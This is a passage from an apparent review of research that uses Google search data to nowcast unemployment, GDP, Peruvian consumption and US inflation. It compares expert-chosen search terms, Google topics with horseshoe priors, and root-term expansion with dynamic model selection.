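| "Redundancy" | −11% | −7% | −10% | −9% | −8% |
| 21-term index | +1% | −6% | −8% | −7% | −9% |
| Vacancies survey | −20% | +1% | +1% | −14% | −8% |
| Employment survey | −20% | +4% | +4% | −12% | −7% |

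In week 1, the surveys did better even though they described the previous month. In weeks 3 and 4, the two search models were the only individual models to beat the benchmark. The survey models used the same past value of unemployment and still did slightly worse than the benchmark, so the search models' gain probably came from the searches. In week 5, the surveys for the month being forecast arrived, and the best of them overtook the search data. The search models' advantage therefore lasted about two weeks, which could matter to a central bank that has to set interest rates then.

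The additional 20 terms did not help here. "Redundancy" alone had a lower error than the index until week 6, after which the index was only marginally better. Smith recommends using search data alongside surveys rather than in place of them.

### Searches for jobs in France and the US

In *Can Google Data Help Predict French Youth Unemployment?*, Fondeur and Karamé (2012) chose the kind of term that Smith rejected. They used "emploi" ("job" or "employment"), which they considered the simplest way for a jobseeker to find websites with vacancies. They predicted the number of registered jobseekers aged 15 to 24 because young people are more likely to use the internet. Google also handled about 90 per cent of searches in France, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the US at the time.

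Their model treats the monthly number of jobseekers as a weekly series with most of its values missing. It splits both series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and noise, then links the slopes of the two trends:

$$d^{\text{jobseekers}}_t = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 d^{\text{search}}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

If $\alpha_1$ is positive, a faster rise in searches for "emploi" raises the estimated growth in youth unemployment in the same week. Because the model links only the slopes, a shared seasonal pattern cannot make the searches look useful. Fondeur and Karamé found that the model predicted better with this link than without it. Their data run from January 2004 to the summer of 2011 and contain one major turning point, in December 2008, when both series changed direction.

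D'Amuri and Marcucci (2012), in *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting unemployment*, used US searches for "jobs", minus searches for "Steve Jobs". They chose "jobs" partly because it was the most popular job-search term they considered. When searches for "facebook" were at their peak, "jobs" had about a tenth as many. The term is also common among all kinds of jobseekers, so a shock to one occupation should not distort its search volume much. They acknowledged that employed people search for "jobs" too, but argued that this would only make the forecasts less precise.

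D'Amuri and Marcucci also matched the timing of the search data to the official survey. The US unemployment rate refers to the week containing the 12th of the month and counts people who looked for work in the four weeks ending with that week, so they averaged searches over those four weeks instead of the calendar month.

They compared more than 500 models, which included searches, first claims for unemployment benefits, both or neither. For forecasts one month ahead, the best model with searches had an MSFE 28 per cent lower than the best one without, when both used data from 2004 onwards, and 18 per cent lower than the best model estimated on data back to 1967. At three months ahead, the reductions were 40 and 22 per cent. In terms of RMSE, these four reductions are 15, 9, 23 and 12 per cent.

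D'Amuri and Marcucci also replaced "jobs" with two less popular terms, "job center" and "collect unemployment". They found that "job center" improved forecasts up to three months ahead, but did not report the same for "collect unemployment". A combined index of all three terms did better than "jobs" alone.

In the other check, they chose the keyword unrelated to job search that had the highest correlation with unemployment in the estimation sample. Someone using correlation screening might have picked this keyword, but models with it never ranked among the best. Although this was only one keyword, few studies put a false predictor through the same forecasting test as an expert's choice.

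### Why Tuhkuri found smaller gains

Tuhkuri (2016), in *Forecasting Unemployment with Google Searches*, doubted that the US gains were so large. Tuhkuri thought searches for "jobs" rise for many reasons unrelated to unemployment, whereas a laid-off worker's first search is likely to be about benefits. Tuhkuri listed 125 terms about unemployment benefits and kept the 13 with the highest search volumes, according to data from Google's advertising service. Half of the searches were for "unemployment benefits". Selecting terms by search volume cannot favour those that happened to fit past unemployment.

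Tuhkuri joined the 13 terms into a single query that counts a search if it matches any of them. Common terms therefore get more weight, unlike in Smith's index. The benchmark predicts the unemployment rate from its values in the previous month and the same month a year earlier. Tuhkuri estimated it on a moving window of 48 months and tested it from January 2008 to October 2014.

Adding search data reduced the average absolute percentage error by 4 per cent for the current month and 7 per cent for the next, but neither reduction was statistically significant. It increased the error for forecasts two to five months ahead. During the recession of December 2007 to June 2009, search data reduced the error by 18 per cent for the current month and 34 per cent for the next, and the reduction for the next month was statistically significant.

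These averages imply that adding search data made the forecasts slightly worse outside the recession, by roughly 3 per cent for the current month and 6 per cent for the next. Choi and Varian's results for unemployment claims followed the same pattern. Tuhkuri's model captured the first jump in unemployment but then predicted rates that were too low, probably because people look up benefits when they lose their jobs but not every month that they are out of work.

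Tuhkuri suggests that D'Amuri and Marcucci found larger gains because they reported the best of more than 500 models. That probably explains part of the gap, since the best of many similar models is ahead partly by luck. D'Amuri and Marcucci partly addressed this with a test that discards only models that are significantly worse than the best. Only about a third of the remaining models used the search index, which means many models without search data were not significantly worse than the best.

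But the two studies disagree less than it appears from the headline figures. Tuhkuri compares a 40 per cent reduction in squared errors with much smaller reductions in absolute errors. D'Amuri and Marcucci's data end in June 2011, so the recession and its aftermath dominate their tests, and Tuhkuri's own gains for the recession are just as large. They disagree mainly about longer forecast horizons, where D'Amuri and Marcucci found their largest gains and Tuhkuri found none that lasted.

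Tuhkuri also estimated the relationship across the 50 states, where unemployment rose at different times and by different amounts. After controlling for each state's past unemployment and its usual level, more searches still went with higher unemployment, but the coefficient was less than half the national one. This evidence is in-sample, but it makes it less likely that the national result is a coincidence of two series that both jumped in 2008.

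### Why a causal reason helps

Expert choice helps statistically mainly by raising the share of real predictors among the candidate terms. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of real predictors and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of useless ones. If half of the terms on an expert's list are real predictors, about 94 per cent of those that pass will be real. If only one in 1,000 is real, as might happen in an unfiltered pool, the figure is about 2 per cent. Niesert and colleagues advise hand-picking terms for the same reason.

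A causal reason also gives some grounds to expect the relationship to last. People who lose their jobs next year will still need to know about benefits, whereas a chance correlation could end at any time. A forecaster who knows the reason can also see when to stop trusting a term, for example when the government abolishes the benefit it names.

### Unreported trials

The advantage shrinks if the expert tries many terms and reports only the one that worked. Fondeur and Karamé write that they "tried several keywords" before concluding that "emploi" was best, but they do not name the others or say how they compared the terms. If a researcher tests ten plausible but useless terms, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. Choosing a term this way is correlation screening on a small list, and readers cannot correct for it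 without knowing how many terms were tried.

Published papers often say little about why they chose their search terms. *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences* (Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, 2025) reviewed 360 studies from 2010 to 2021. Only 58 per cent gave any reason for their keywords, even counting weak ones, and 7 per cent appealed to theory. About 16 per cent cited popularity and 14 per cent copied keywords from earlier work. Only 35 per cent checked whether the keywords measured what they were meant to measure, and this share fell from 44 per cent in 2014 to 33 per cent in 2021.

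Few of these studies were forecasts. Forecasters can check their chosen terms with an out-of-sample test, which many other researchers can't do, as long as they didn't use data from the test period to choose the terms. Tuhkuri's rule of taking the most popular terms from a written list is a simple safeguard, because another researcher can repeat it and see which terms were excluded.

### Changing vocabulary and changing motives

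Even a well-chosen term can stop working when people change how they search. Hölzl and colleagues give the example of the pandemic, which people might look up as "coronavirus", "covid" or "pandemic". Data for only one of these terms could fall because people switched to another, even if their interest in the pandemic had not changed. Google can also influence wording through the search completions it has suggested since 2008. These are based partly on what others have typed, so a popular phrase can become more popular just because Google suggests it.

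Combining several phrases into one query, as Tuhkuri did, helps when people switch from one phrase on the list to another, but not when they search the same words for different reasons. Searches for US unemployment benefits jumped in July 2010, when President Obama signed an extension of benefits, and again in January 2014, when the extension ended. Tuhkuri attributes both spikes to news about the policy rather than to unemployment. Controlling for them made the gains from search data about a tenth larger, but a forecaster working in real time would have had to recognise each spike as it happened.

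Correlation screening is just as exposed to these changes, and its users often can't explain why a term worked, while an expert at least knows what to watch for. But revising the list gives the forecaster another chance to pick whichever terms fit best, so the forecaster should judge a revised list only on data that arrive after the revision.

### Terms that experts miss

An expert who chooses only search terms about benefits will miss unemployed people who are not entitled to any, and terms about layoffs alone will miss people who have been out of work for a year. D'Amuri and Marcucci's combined index did better than "jobs" alone, so adding two less popular terms helped. Google's related searches are an obvious source of more terms, but they can add little when nearly all of them repeat the starting word, as in Smith's list.

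Leaving out a useful search term is usually a smaller mistake than including a false one, because the omission only misses a possible improvement, while a false predictor makes the forecast worse. Omissions matter more when a few obvious terms cannot cover the target. Unemployment has "redundancy" and "unemployment benefits", but GDP adds up millions of different decisions to produce, spend and invest, and no single phrase comes close to describing it.

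## Expert-chosen topics and categories in nowcasts of US GDP

An expert nowcasting a target as broad as GDP has to pick many search series, each covering part of the economy. Kohns and Bhattacharjee (2020), in *Developments on the Bayesian Structural Time Series Model*, initially nowcast US GDP growth with 27 series found by root-term expansion. In the final version of the study, they replaced these with 37 topics and categories they chose themselves. They justified both lists in nearly the same words, as the best guarantee of economically relevant series, and did not test one against the other.

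### The list

Kohns and Bhattacharjee call their selection "subjective", but they based much of it on earlier research, including Woloszko's.

| Part of the economy | Topics and categories |
|---|---|
| Crisis | Economic crisis, Crisis, Recession |
| Labour market | Unemployment benefits, Jobs, Unemployment, Welfare & Unemployment |
| Bankruptcy | Bankruptcy, Foreclosure |
| Credit and personal finance | Investment, Mortgage, Interest rate, Credit & Lending, Investing |
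| Consumption | Autos & Vehicles, Vehicle Brands, Vehicle Licensing & Registration, Food & Drink, Grocery & Food Retailers, Hotels & Accommodations, Home & Garden, Sports |
| News | Business News, Economy News |
| Housing | Affordable housing, House price index |
| Business and industry | Construction Consulting & Contracting, Business Services, Transportation & Logistics, Manufacturing |
| Health | Health |

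Consumption has the most entries because it makes up so much of US GDP. The printed list has only 31 entries, not 37, so another researcher could not rebuild the pool exactly.

Kohns and Bhattacharjee preferred topics and categories to single search terms, partly because words such as "jobs" are ambiguous. Many terms also relate to several subjects, which makes their coefficients hard to interpret. When they downloaded the same series seven times, topics and categories varied much less between downloads than single terms did.

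### The horseshoe prior

Search data are monthly and GDP is quarterly, so Kohns and Bhattacharjee enter each month of the quarter as a separate predictor. The 37 search series and 15 economic and financial series therefore become 156 predictors, but the first estimation sample has only 45 quarters.

They start from Scott and Varian's BSTS model and, in two of their versions, replace spike-and-slab selection with the horseshoe prior. For the coefficient on predictor $j$, this is

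$$\beta_j \sim N\left(0,\; \lambda_j^2\nu^2\sigma^2\right), \qquad \lambda_j \sim C^+(0,1), \qquad \nu \sim C^+(0,1)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance and $C^+$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, which has only positive values and a very long tail. The scale $\nu$ is common to all predictors and sets the overall amount of shrinkage. The scale $\lambda_j$ applies to predictor $j$ alone. If the predictors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the prior multiplies the ordinary regression coefficient by

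$$\frac{T\nu^2\lambda_j^2}{1+T\nu^2\lambda_j^2}$$

where $T$ is the number of quarters. Suppose $T = 45$ and $\nu = 0.05$. A predictor with $\lambda_j = 1$ keeps 10 per cent of its coefficient, and one with $\lambda_j = 10$ keeps 92 per cent. Half of all half-Cauchy values are below 1, but about 6 per cent are above 10. Most series therefore end up with almost no effect, while a few keep nearly all of theirs. Ridge regression would shrink all these coefficients by the same percentage.

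The horseshoe prior never makes a coefficient exactly zero, so to see which series matter, Kohns and Bhattacharjee add a step that sets small coefficients to zero in each round of the estimation. They then count how often each series keeps a nonzero coefficient.

At some dates in the quarter, the new models had errors up to 40 per cent lower than Scott and Varian's original model. Because all of these models used the same search series, the gain comes from the new priors, which also restrain the trend, and is not evidence that the series were well chosen.

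However, the priors may suit an expert's list better than an unfiltered pool. In simulations where many predictors mattered, the new models improved on the original's coefficient estimates by well over 50 per cent. Where only a few mattered, the original was slightly better, although it had the advantage of being given the number to expect.

### Errors over the quarter

Kohns and Bhattacharjee make 37 nowcasts of each quarter, following the order in which data normally arrive. They use the figures available at the time, before later revisions. The pre-pandemic test covers about 18 quarters, from 2015 to the end of 2019.

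| Nowcast | Timing | What arrives | Reported change in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First day of month 1 | Nothing about the quarter | Starting point |
| 2 | End of month 1 | First month of searches | Falls by 7 to 25%, depending on the model |
| 13 | End of month 2 | Second month of searches | Modest gains with the horseshoe prior; original model gets worse |
| 25 | End of month 3 | Third month of searches | Falls by 15% with revised spike-and-slab; modest gains with the horseshoe prior; original model gets worse |
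| 37 | Month 5 | Last housing figures | – |

The early gain of 7 to 25 per cent is relative to having no data for the quarter, so other early data might have done as well. For example, the consumer sentiment index comes out on the fourth Friday of the month, usually a few days before the month's searches are complete, but the calendar puts the searches first. In the 2020 version, interest rates and credit spreads came before the searches, and Kohns and Bhattacharjee found only slight improvements when the first search data arrived. They also changed the list and the sample between versions, so the order may not be the main reason for the difference.

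A fair test of the search data would run the same model with and without them at every date. For the years before the pandemic, Kohns and Bhattacharjee compare their models with only one that lacks search data, an autoregressive model that predicts GDP growth from its own last four values. The horseshoe models beat it significantly at all 37 dates, including the first, when they had no search data for the quarter. Something other than the current quarter's searches, perhaps the trend component, must therefore explain at least part of their advantage. The revised spike-and-slab model beat it significantly only from the second date onwards, which is better evidence that the searches helped.

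They compared nowcasts with and without search data for the pandemic. Neither version predicted the full collapse of GDP in the second quarter of 2020, but adding searches sharply lowered the bottom of the forecast range. In another version, which allows for extreme errors, the central nowcast also fell a lot when the third month of searches arrived, but the forecast range was very wide even in the calm years before the pandemic. None of these models predicted the rebound well.

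### "Business News" and "Investing"

In every model for which Kohns and Bhattacharjee report inclusion probabilities, "Business News" and "Investing" had the highest of all the search series. More searches for business news were associated with lower GDP growth, and more searches about investing with higher growth. Kohns and Bhattacharjee suggest that people follow business news when they fear a recession and look for investments when they have money to spare.

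Both explanations are plausible, but the probabilities are in-sample and the sample contains two deep recessions. "Business News" spikes in recessions and is otherwise flat, so a few quarters probably account for most of its apparent value. A forecaster might also get the same signal from the news itself. Briand and colleagues found newspaper headlines more useful than searches for predicting inflation, and Kohns and Bhattacharjee leave open whether the two sources contain overlapping information about GDP.

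Woloszko also found that searches about investment were associated with higher growth. This only weakly confirms Kohns and Bhattacharjee's finding, since they drew on Woloszko's list and the two studies share many years of US data.

### The OECD Weekly Tracker

Woloszko's GDP model is the basis of the OECD Weekly Tracker, which estimates GDP growth each week for 46 countries. The model's search series range from restaurants and home appliances to maritime transport and food banks. Woloszko chose them by judgement, citing earlier research that this may work better than data-driven selection.

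The Tracker first uses a neural network to estimate how year-on-year growth in quarterly GDP relates to year-on-year growth in searches. Topics enter as levels instead, because they are less seasonal. The effect of a search series can differ between countries and need not be linear. For example, searches for unemployment benefits affect the estimate more when they are already high. Woloszko averages five networks with different random starting values, then applies the result to weekly searches. This assumes that the quarterly relationship also holds from week to week, which nobody can check directly because there are no official weekly GDP figures.

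Woloszko tested the quarterly model against an autoregressive model with four past values over the period 2006 to 2020. The quarterly model's RMSE was 17 per cent lower than the benchmark's in the median country and 51 per cent lower for the US, but it was higher in 11 of the 43 countries with published results.

The US result is largely due to a weak benchmark. Woloszko also divides each RMSE by the standard deviation of GDP growth, which is roughly the error from predicting average growth every quarter. Comparing the two ratios shows how well the benchmark did.

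| Country | Tracker's RMSE relative to the benchmark's | Tracker's RMSE relative to the standard deviation | Benchmark's RMSE relative to the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.39 | 0.92 | 2.36 |
| US | 0.49 | 0.62 | 1.27 |
| Japan | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Germany | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| UK | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| France | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the US, the benchmark did about 27 per cent worse than a constant forecast of average growth. That makes it a poor benchmark, even though a real forecaster would not have known the average for the whole period in advance. The Tracker still beat the constant by 38 per cent, so it clearly contained some information about growth. In Poland, the country where it did best by Woloszko's main measure, it beat the constant by only 8 per cent.

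The Tracker's published data end on 23 April 2023, according to Alphacast's *[DISCONTINUED] Activity* dataset. The OECD wrote on its *Weekly Tracker of GDP growth* page that it had stopped releasing new data while it revised the Tracker for the "post-COVID world".

### Hindsight in expert lists

Kohns and Bhattacharjee may have chosen their "foreclosure" topic partly with hindsight about the 2008 crisis. Because the crisis is in the estimation sample, hindsight can make the in-sample fit and the inclusion probabilities look better. But it gives the pre-pandemic nowcasts no unfair advantage, because the first is for 2015, by which time any economist would have known about foreclosures.

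Woloszko's test is more exposed to hindsight because it starts in 2006. The topics, published in November 2020, include "Housing bubble", "Foreclosure" and "Public debt". At each date, Woloszko estimated the network using only earlier data, but the list already reflected the events of 2008 and the euro area's debt crisis. Even so, the RMSE for 2008 and 2009 was only 8 per cent below the benchmark's in the median country. The network had so few earlier quarters to learn from that even a perfect list might not have done much better.

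For the first half of 2020, the reduction was 41 per cent. Both studies published their final lists after the pandemic began, and neither identifies which series the researchers had chosen before then. "Hotels & Accommodations" and "Health" are reasonable choices at any time, but they are also categories a researcher would add after seeing the pandemic's effects on travel and hospitals.

Google's topics can also contain hindsight. Woloszko notes that the topic "Economic crisis" includes searches for "subprimes". In 2006, a topic with that name might have covered different queries, because few people then connected subprime mortgages with an economic crisis. Re-estimating the model at each date cannot remove this hindsight.

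The cleanest remedy is to publish the list first and then test it on GDP figures released later. Woloszko could do this for only one quarter, the third quarter of 2020. Across the 22 countries that had reported GDP by the time of writing, the average error was about one percentage point, while GDP in the median country was nearly 5 per cent lower than a year earlier. That is a good result for a very volatile period.

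### Food and tourism searches in Peru

Tenorio, Alpiste and colleagues (2025), in *An Artificial Trend Index for Private Consumption Using Google Trends*, applied expert choice to private consumption in Peru, a narrower target than GDP. Private consumption makes up about 64 per cent of the country's GDP, and the official figures arrive about 45 days after the quarter ends. Tenorio and colleagues drew about 130 literal search terms from earlier research, including "KFC", "Netflix" and "Machu Picchu", and grouped them under headings such as food, transport and tourism.

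They narrowed these to 26 terms for their consumption index, partly by matching them to the official spending categories and partly by checking their correlations with consumption at various leads and lags. The method therefore combines expert choice with correlation screening. The pandemic could account for much of the correlation, since lockdowns reduced both spending and hotel searches at the same time.

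Tenorio and colleagues then added each group of searches to a model based on employment, credit and prices, and reserved June 2022 to October 2024 for testing. They conclude that food and tourism searches were the most useful, with mean squared forecast errors (MSFEs) of 2.35 and 2.02, compared with 3.56 to 4.51 for the other three groups. Using all five groups together gave a lower MSFE of 1.69.

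The sizes of these errors are uncertain because the reported RMSEs are not the square roots of the MSFEs. For transport, the MSFE is 3.61, so the RMSE should be 1.90, but the reported RMSE is 6.45. Tenorio and colleagues report significance tests against the model without searches but don't report that model's error, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### What a category hides

The terms Tenorio and colleagues published show that their "Food" group is about eating out. The only terms remaining in it are "restaurants" and, in one list, "Pizza Hut". This makes the result easier to understand, since people cut back on restaurants before groceries.

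Such a check is not possible with Google's own "Food & Drink" category. If the category improved a nowcast, nobody outside Google could tell whether the useful searches were for restaurants, recipes or supermarket deliveries. The same is true of "Business News", which could contain searches about recessions, individual companies or the stock market.

A topic's contents may also change without the forecaster noticing, because they depend partly on the links people click, and users' habits change. Woloszko uses many series partly so that a break in one has little effect on the nowcast, but this offers less protection when Google changes how it collects all its data, as it did in 2011 and 2016.

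Shrinkage is slow to correct for such changes. A series that predicted GDP well in the past will keep a large coefficient until enough new data show that it no longer does, and there are only four new GDP observations a year.

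## Root-term expansion for nine US macroeconomic indicators

Root-term expansion produces a list of search terms that other researchers can inspect, unlike the contents of a Google category. Koop and Onorante (2013), in *Macroeconomic Nowcasting Using Google Probabilities*, used it to nowcast nine monthly US indicators. These are unemployment, industrial production, the money supply, four inflation rates (consumer prices, wages, oil and commodities), a Chicago Fed index of financial conditions, and the term spread, which is the ten-year Treasury rate minus the Federal Reserve's short-term rate.

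### From nine names to 259 terms

Koop and Onorante wanted to leave as little as possible to their own judgement. For each indicator, they followed these steps:

1. Search Google Trends for the indicator's name, such as "inflation".
2. Collect the related searches that Google lists.
3. Repeat step 2 for each of those related searches.
4. Delete duplicates.
5. Remove by hand only terms with no economic meaning, such as the food searches that come up for "spread".
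6. Keep every other term, however poorly it might predict, and assign it to the indicator that started the search.

Google's *Find related searches* defines the top related searches as those that people most often make in the same session as the starting term. Because the list depends on these shared sessions and not on any comparison with the target indicator, it is unlikely to include a term like "spider solitaire", which Google Correlate matched to US unemployment.

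The result was 259 terms, although the published appendix lists only 257.

| Indicator | Terms listed | Plausible entries | Doubtful entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage inflation | 72 | "average wages", "real wages" | "nfl minimum salary", "workers compensation ohio" |
| Consumer price inflation | 55 | "us inflation rate", "consumer price index" | "india inflation", "definition inflation" |
| Term spread | 42 | "fed rate cut", "interest rate forecast" | "interest rate calculator" |
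| Unemployment | 38 | "unemployment office", "unemployment benefits" | "unemployment great depression", "subsidies" |
| Industrial production | 29 | "recession", "business cycle" | "tax calculator", "production company" |
| Oil price inflation | 9 | "oil price", "gasoline price" | "electricity price" |
| Financial conditions | 5 | "investment banking" | "goldman sachs", "stock compensation" |
| Money supply | 4 | "monetary policy" | "money" |
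| Commodity price inflation | 3 | "food price", "copper price" | – |

Expansion can turn up local terms that an economist elsewhere would probably not have thought of. One entry is "Marvin unemployment". MARVIN was the automated system through which people in Michigan claimed unemployment benefits.

Other search terms are only loosely related to their indicator. "Workers compensation" is insurance for injuries at work, and is probably on the list because "compensation" also means pay. None of the 42 search terms for the term spread is about the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

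The longer lists also contain many overlapping terms. Of the 55 inflation terms, 37 include the word "inflation", so the series for "inflation" alone already counts those searches. The same was true of "redundancy" in Smith's British list.

### Averaging the terms

Koop and Onorante combined each list into a single search variable. If $S_{ij,t}$ is the Google Trends value of term $j$ for indicator $i$ in the last week of month $t$, and there are $n_i$ terms, the variable is

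$$Z_{i,t} = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} S_{ij,t}$$

For rarer terms, which Google supplied only by month, they used the monthly value.

A simple average protects against false predictors because its weights do not depend on the target. A regression on all 55 inflation terms could give "india inflation" a large coefficient if its search volume happened to match past US inflation, whereas the average always gives it a weight of 1/55.

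Averaging also reduces random error. Suppose each useful series is the sum of a common signal with a variance of 1 and an independent error with a variance of 4. A single series has a correlation of 0.45 with the signal, while the average of 55 such series has a correlation of 0.97. If 27 of the 55 were pure noise with the same total variance, the correlation would still be 0.87. The real benefit is smaller because near-duplicate terms share much of their error.

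A jump in one term moves the average much more when the list is short. If "goldman sachs" jumps from 20 to 100 because the bank is in the news, the five-term average for financial conditions rises by 16 points. The same jump in "india inflation" raises the inflation average by only 1.5 points. Averaging also does not remove a trend that all the terms share, such as the decline caused by the growth in Google's user base. Koop and Onorante describe no adjustment for trends or seasonal patterns.

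With equal weights, the best terms count no more than the worst. If "unemployment office" carried most of the useful information about layoffs, it would still make up only 1/38 of the unemployment variable. Terms with opposite meanings can also cancel out. Seventeen of the 55 inflation terms contain the word "deflation", so the average could rise whether people fear higher prices or lower ones.

### Search volume as a regressor or a weight

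The first use of the search variables is the conventional one, as extra predictors:

$$y_t = X_{t-1}'\beta + Z_t'\gamma + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the target and $X_{t-1}$ holds the previous month's values of the other eight indicators. $Z_t$, as Koop and Onorante define it, holds the search variables for those eight but not the target's own. The inflation nowcasts therefore use searches about unemployment, wages, oil and so on, but not the 55 inflation terms. Every model also has an intercept and two past values of the target.

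Dynamic model selection and dynamic model averaging both estimate a separate model for every combination of predictors, so eight indicators give 256 models. The coefficients can change over time, and a model's probability rises when it predicts well. Dynamic model selection uses only the most probable model each month, while dynamic model averaging averages the forecasts from all the models, weighted by their probabilities.

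The second use was new. Koop and Onorante reasoned that a surge in searches about oil prices may not show whether oil is getting dearer or cheaper, but may show that oil currently matters for the economy. They therefore use search volume to help decide which indicators enter the model. Let $g_{i,t} = Z_{i,t}/100$. The search-based probability of model $j$ is

$$p_{t,j} = \prod_{i \in \text{in}} g_{i,t} \prod_{i \in \text{out}} (1-g_{i,t})$$

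where "in" and "out" are the indicators that model $j$ includes and excludes. They combine this with the probability based on past accuracy:

$$\pi_{t,j} = \omega\,\frac{q_{t-1,j}^{\,0.99}}{\sum_l q_{t-1,l}^{\,0.99}} + (1-\omega)\,p_{t,j}$$

Here $q_{t-1,j}$ is the model's probability after the previous month's result, and the exponent gradually reduces the influence of older results. Search data have no effect on the weights when $\omega = 1$ and determine them entirely when $\omega = 0$.

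For example, suppose there are only two indicators, with $g = 0.8$ for oil prices and $g = 0.4$ for unemployment. The model with oil alone gets a probability of $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. The model with both gets 0.32, the one with neither 0.12, and the one with unemployment alone 0.08. If $\omega = 0$, dynamic model selection chooses the model with oil alone.

In general, selection with $\omega = 0$ includes an indicator whenever its search variable is above 50. Past accuracy still affects the coefficients but not which indicators enter the model. The cutoff of 50 has no economic meaning, because Google scales each series to its own maximum. A term with one extreme spike has low values in every other month, so its indicator is less likely to enter.

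The scaling can also let later data affect the test. A record number of searches in 2008 lowers the index for 2006, which can change the model the method selects for 2006. A constant change of scale would matter much less in a regression, because the coefficient can adjust. To avoid the problem, a researcher would have to rescale the data at each date using only earlier months.

In *Dynamic Model Averaging in Economics and Finance with fDMA*, Drachal (2020) made the weighting method available in the statistical language R but treated the choice of search terms as a separate topic.

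### Results for inflation

Koop and Onorante first discarded data before 2004 and tested nowcasts from September 2005 to July 2012. The table shows the mean squared forecast errors (MSFEs) for consumer price inflation, measured as a monthly change at an annual rate.

| Method | No search data | Search as regressor | Search as weight, $\omega = 0.5$ | Search as weight, $\omega = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
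| Ordinary regression | 30.75 | 37.23 | – | – |
| Dynamic model averaging | 24.95 | 26.28 | 24.69 | 24.75 |
| Dynamic model selection | 23.28 | 21.08 | 19.35 | 19.13 |

With dynamic model selection, using search data as a regressor lowered the MSFE by 9 per cent, and using it as the only weight lowered it by 18 per cent. The second reduction is equivalent to a 9 per cent fall in RMSE, which took the typical error in the monthly price change from about 0.40 to 0.36 percentage points.

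Adding search data to ordinary regression raised the MSFE by 21 per cent. This mainly illustrates the risk of overfitting, since the regression with search variables has 19 coefficients and the first nowcast used at most 20 months of data.

The MSFE of dynamic model averaging fell by only about 1 per cent, which is harder to explain. If search volume reliably identified the relevant indicators, giving their models more weight should have improved the averaged forecast by more than this. The gain for inflation therefore depends on choosing a single model each month.

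### Results for all nine indicators

The next table shows the results of dynamic model selection for every indicator. The second test uses economic data since 1973 and covers nowcasts from January 2004 to July 2012. It uses search data only as weights, from 2004 onwards. The percentages are changes in MSFE relative to the same method without search data. They are approximate where the MSFEs are small, because Koop and Onorante report rounded values.

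| Indicator | MSFE without search, data since 2004 | Regressor | Weight, $\omega = 0.5$ | Weight, $\omega = 0$ | MSFE without search, data since 1973 | Weight, $\omega = 0.5$ | Weight, $\omega = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 23.28 | −9% | −17% | −18% | 19.39 | −3% | −2% |
| Industrial production | 104.46 | −8% | +5% | +5% | 88.38 | +5% | +5% |
| Unemployment | 0.033 | 0% | 0% | +6% | 0.025 | +12% | +12% |
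| Wage inflation | 5.77 | −4% | −1% | +2% | 5.44 | 0% | −1% |
| Money supply | 29.71 | −5% | −8% | −12% | 22.73 | −10% | −8% |
| Financial conditions | 0.29 | −10% | −28% | −28% | 0.17 | −6% | −6% |
| Oil price inflation | 10,407 | 0% | −14% | −18% | 9,836 | −6% | −8% |
| Commodity price inflation | 2,706 | −3% | +10% | +10% | 2,080 | 0% | 0% |
| Term spread | 0.072 | 0% | +13% | +26% | 0.056 | −5% | −7% |

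In the short sample, weighting by search volume alone produced the largest gains, but it made the nowcasts worse for five of the nine indicators. Using search data as regressors was safer, improving the nowcasts for six indicators and leaving the other three practically unchanged. The published version, *Macroeconomic Nowcasting Using Google Probabilities* (Koop and Onorante, 2019), still reports that search-based weights often do better than conventional dynamic model selection.

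With data since 1973, the best gain for inflation shrinks to about 3 per cent. A likely reason is that the ordinary method can then use three decades of data to identify which indicators matter, whereas in the short sample it starts with less than two years. Search data may be a useful substitute for that long history but add little to it. The two tests also cover slightly different months, which could explain part of the change.

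Unemployment is the most surprising failure, because search data have often helped predict it elsewhere. Its MSFE rose from 0.025 to 0.028, so the typical error grew from about 0.16 to 0.17 percentage points. But if the model leaves out the target's own search variable, these nowcasts didn't use "unemployment office" or the other 37 unemployment terms, and the result is not evidence against them.

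Koop and Onorante do not report significance tests. Under Ashley's assumptions, the 18 per cent gain for inflation would be significant at the 5 per cent level if the correlation between the two models' errors were about 0.85 or higher. For the 3 per cent gain, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.995. Neither threshold accounts for the number of combinations tried.

Other studies give reason for caution about the largest gains. Niesert and colleagues found that search data did little to improve forecasts of US consumer prices, although they used the data as regressors and tested a calmer period. *Forecasting Spot Oil Price Using Google Probabilities* (Drachal, 2017) applied search-based weights to oil prices from 2004 to 2015. The forecasts improved only slightly, and Drachal concluded that searches should have quite a small weight. Koop and Onorante's oil nowcasts, by contrast,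 worked best when searches had all the weight.

### What the expansion contributed

Koop and Onorante did not test a rival list of search terms, so their results cannot show that root-term expansion caused the gains. Running the same models with only the nine starting names would show whether the other 250 terms helped. Replacing the lists with expert-chosen categories would compare expansion with expert choice. If the nowcasts improved just as much after shuffling the search variables among the indicators, the gain would have come from changing how the method selects models, rather than from the meaning of the searches. Koop and Onorante call their search variables "extremely simple" and suggest that better terms or a different way of averaging might improve the results.

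An expanded list can also contain hindsight, even if nobody looks at the target while building it, because Google's related searches depend on what people have been searching for. Koop and Onorante's data run to July 2012, and their list includes "great depression" and "unemployment extension". A forecaster following the same steps in September 2005 might not have found either term.

Yi, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM*, did only one round of expansion, from "unemployment" to 25 terms, before applying a lasso-type penalty. Google Trends produced their list on 11 January 2018, but their test of weekly unemployment claims begins in 2007. Thirteen of the terms combine "unemployment" with the name of a state and would probably have been on the list at any time. "Unemployment extension" is less likely to have been there in 2007, because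 Congress repeatedly extended benefits after the 2008 crisis. The paper re-estimated the coefficients every week using only past data but kept the same 25 terms throughout.

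## Expanding one root term to forecast US employment

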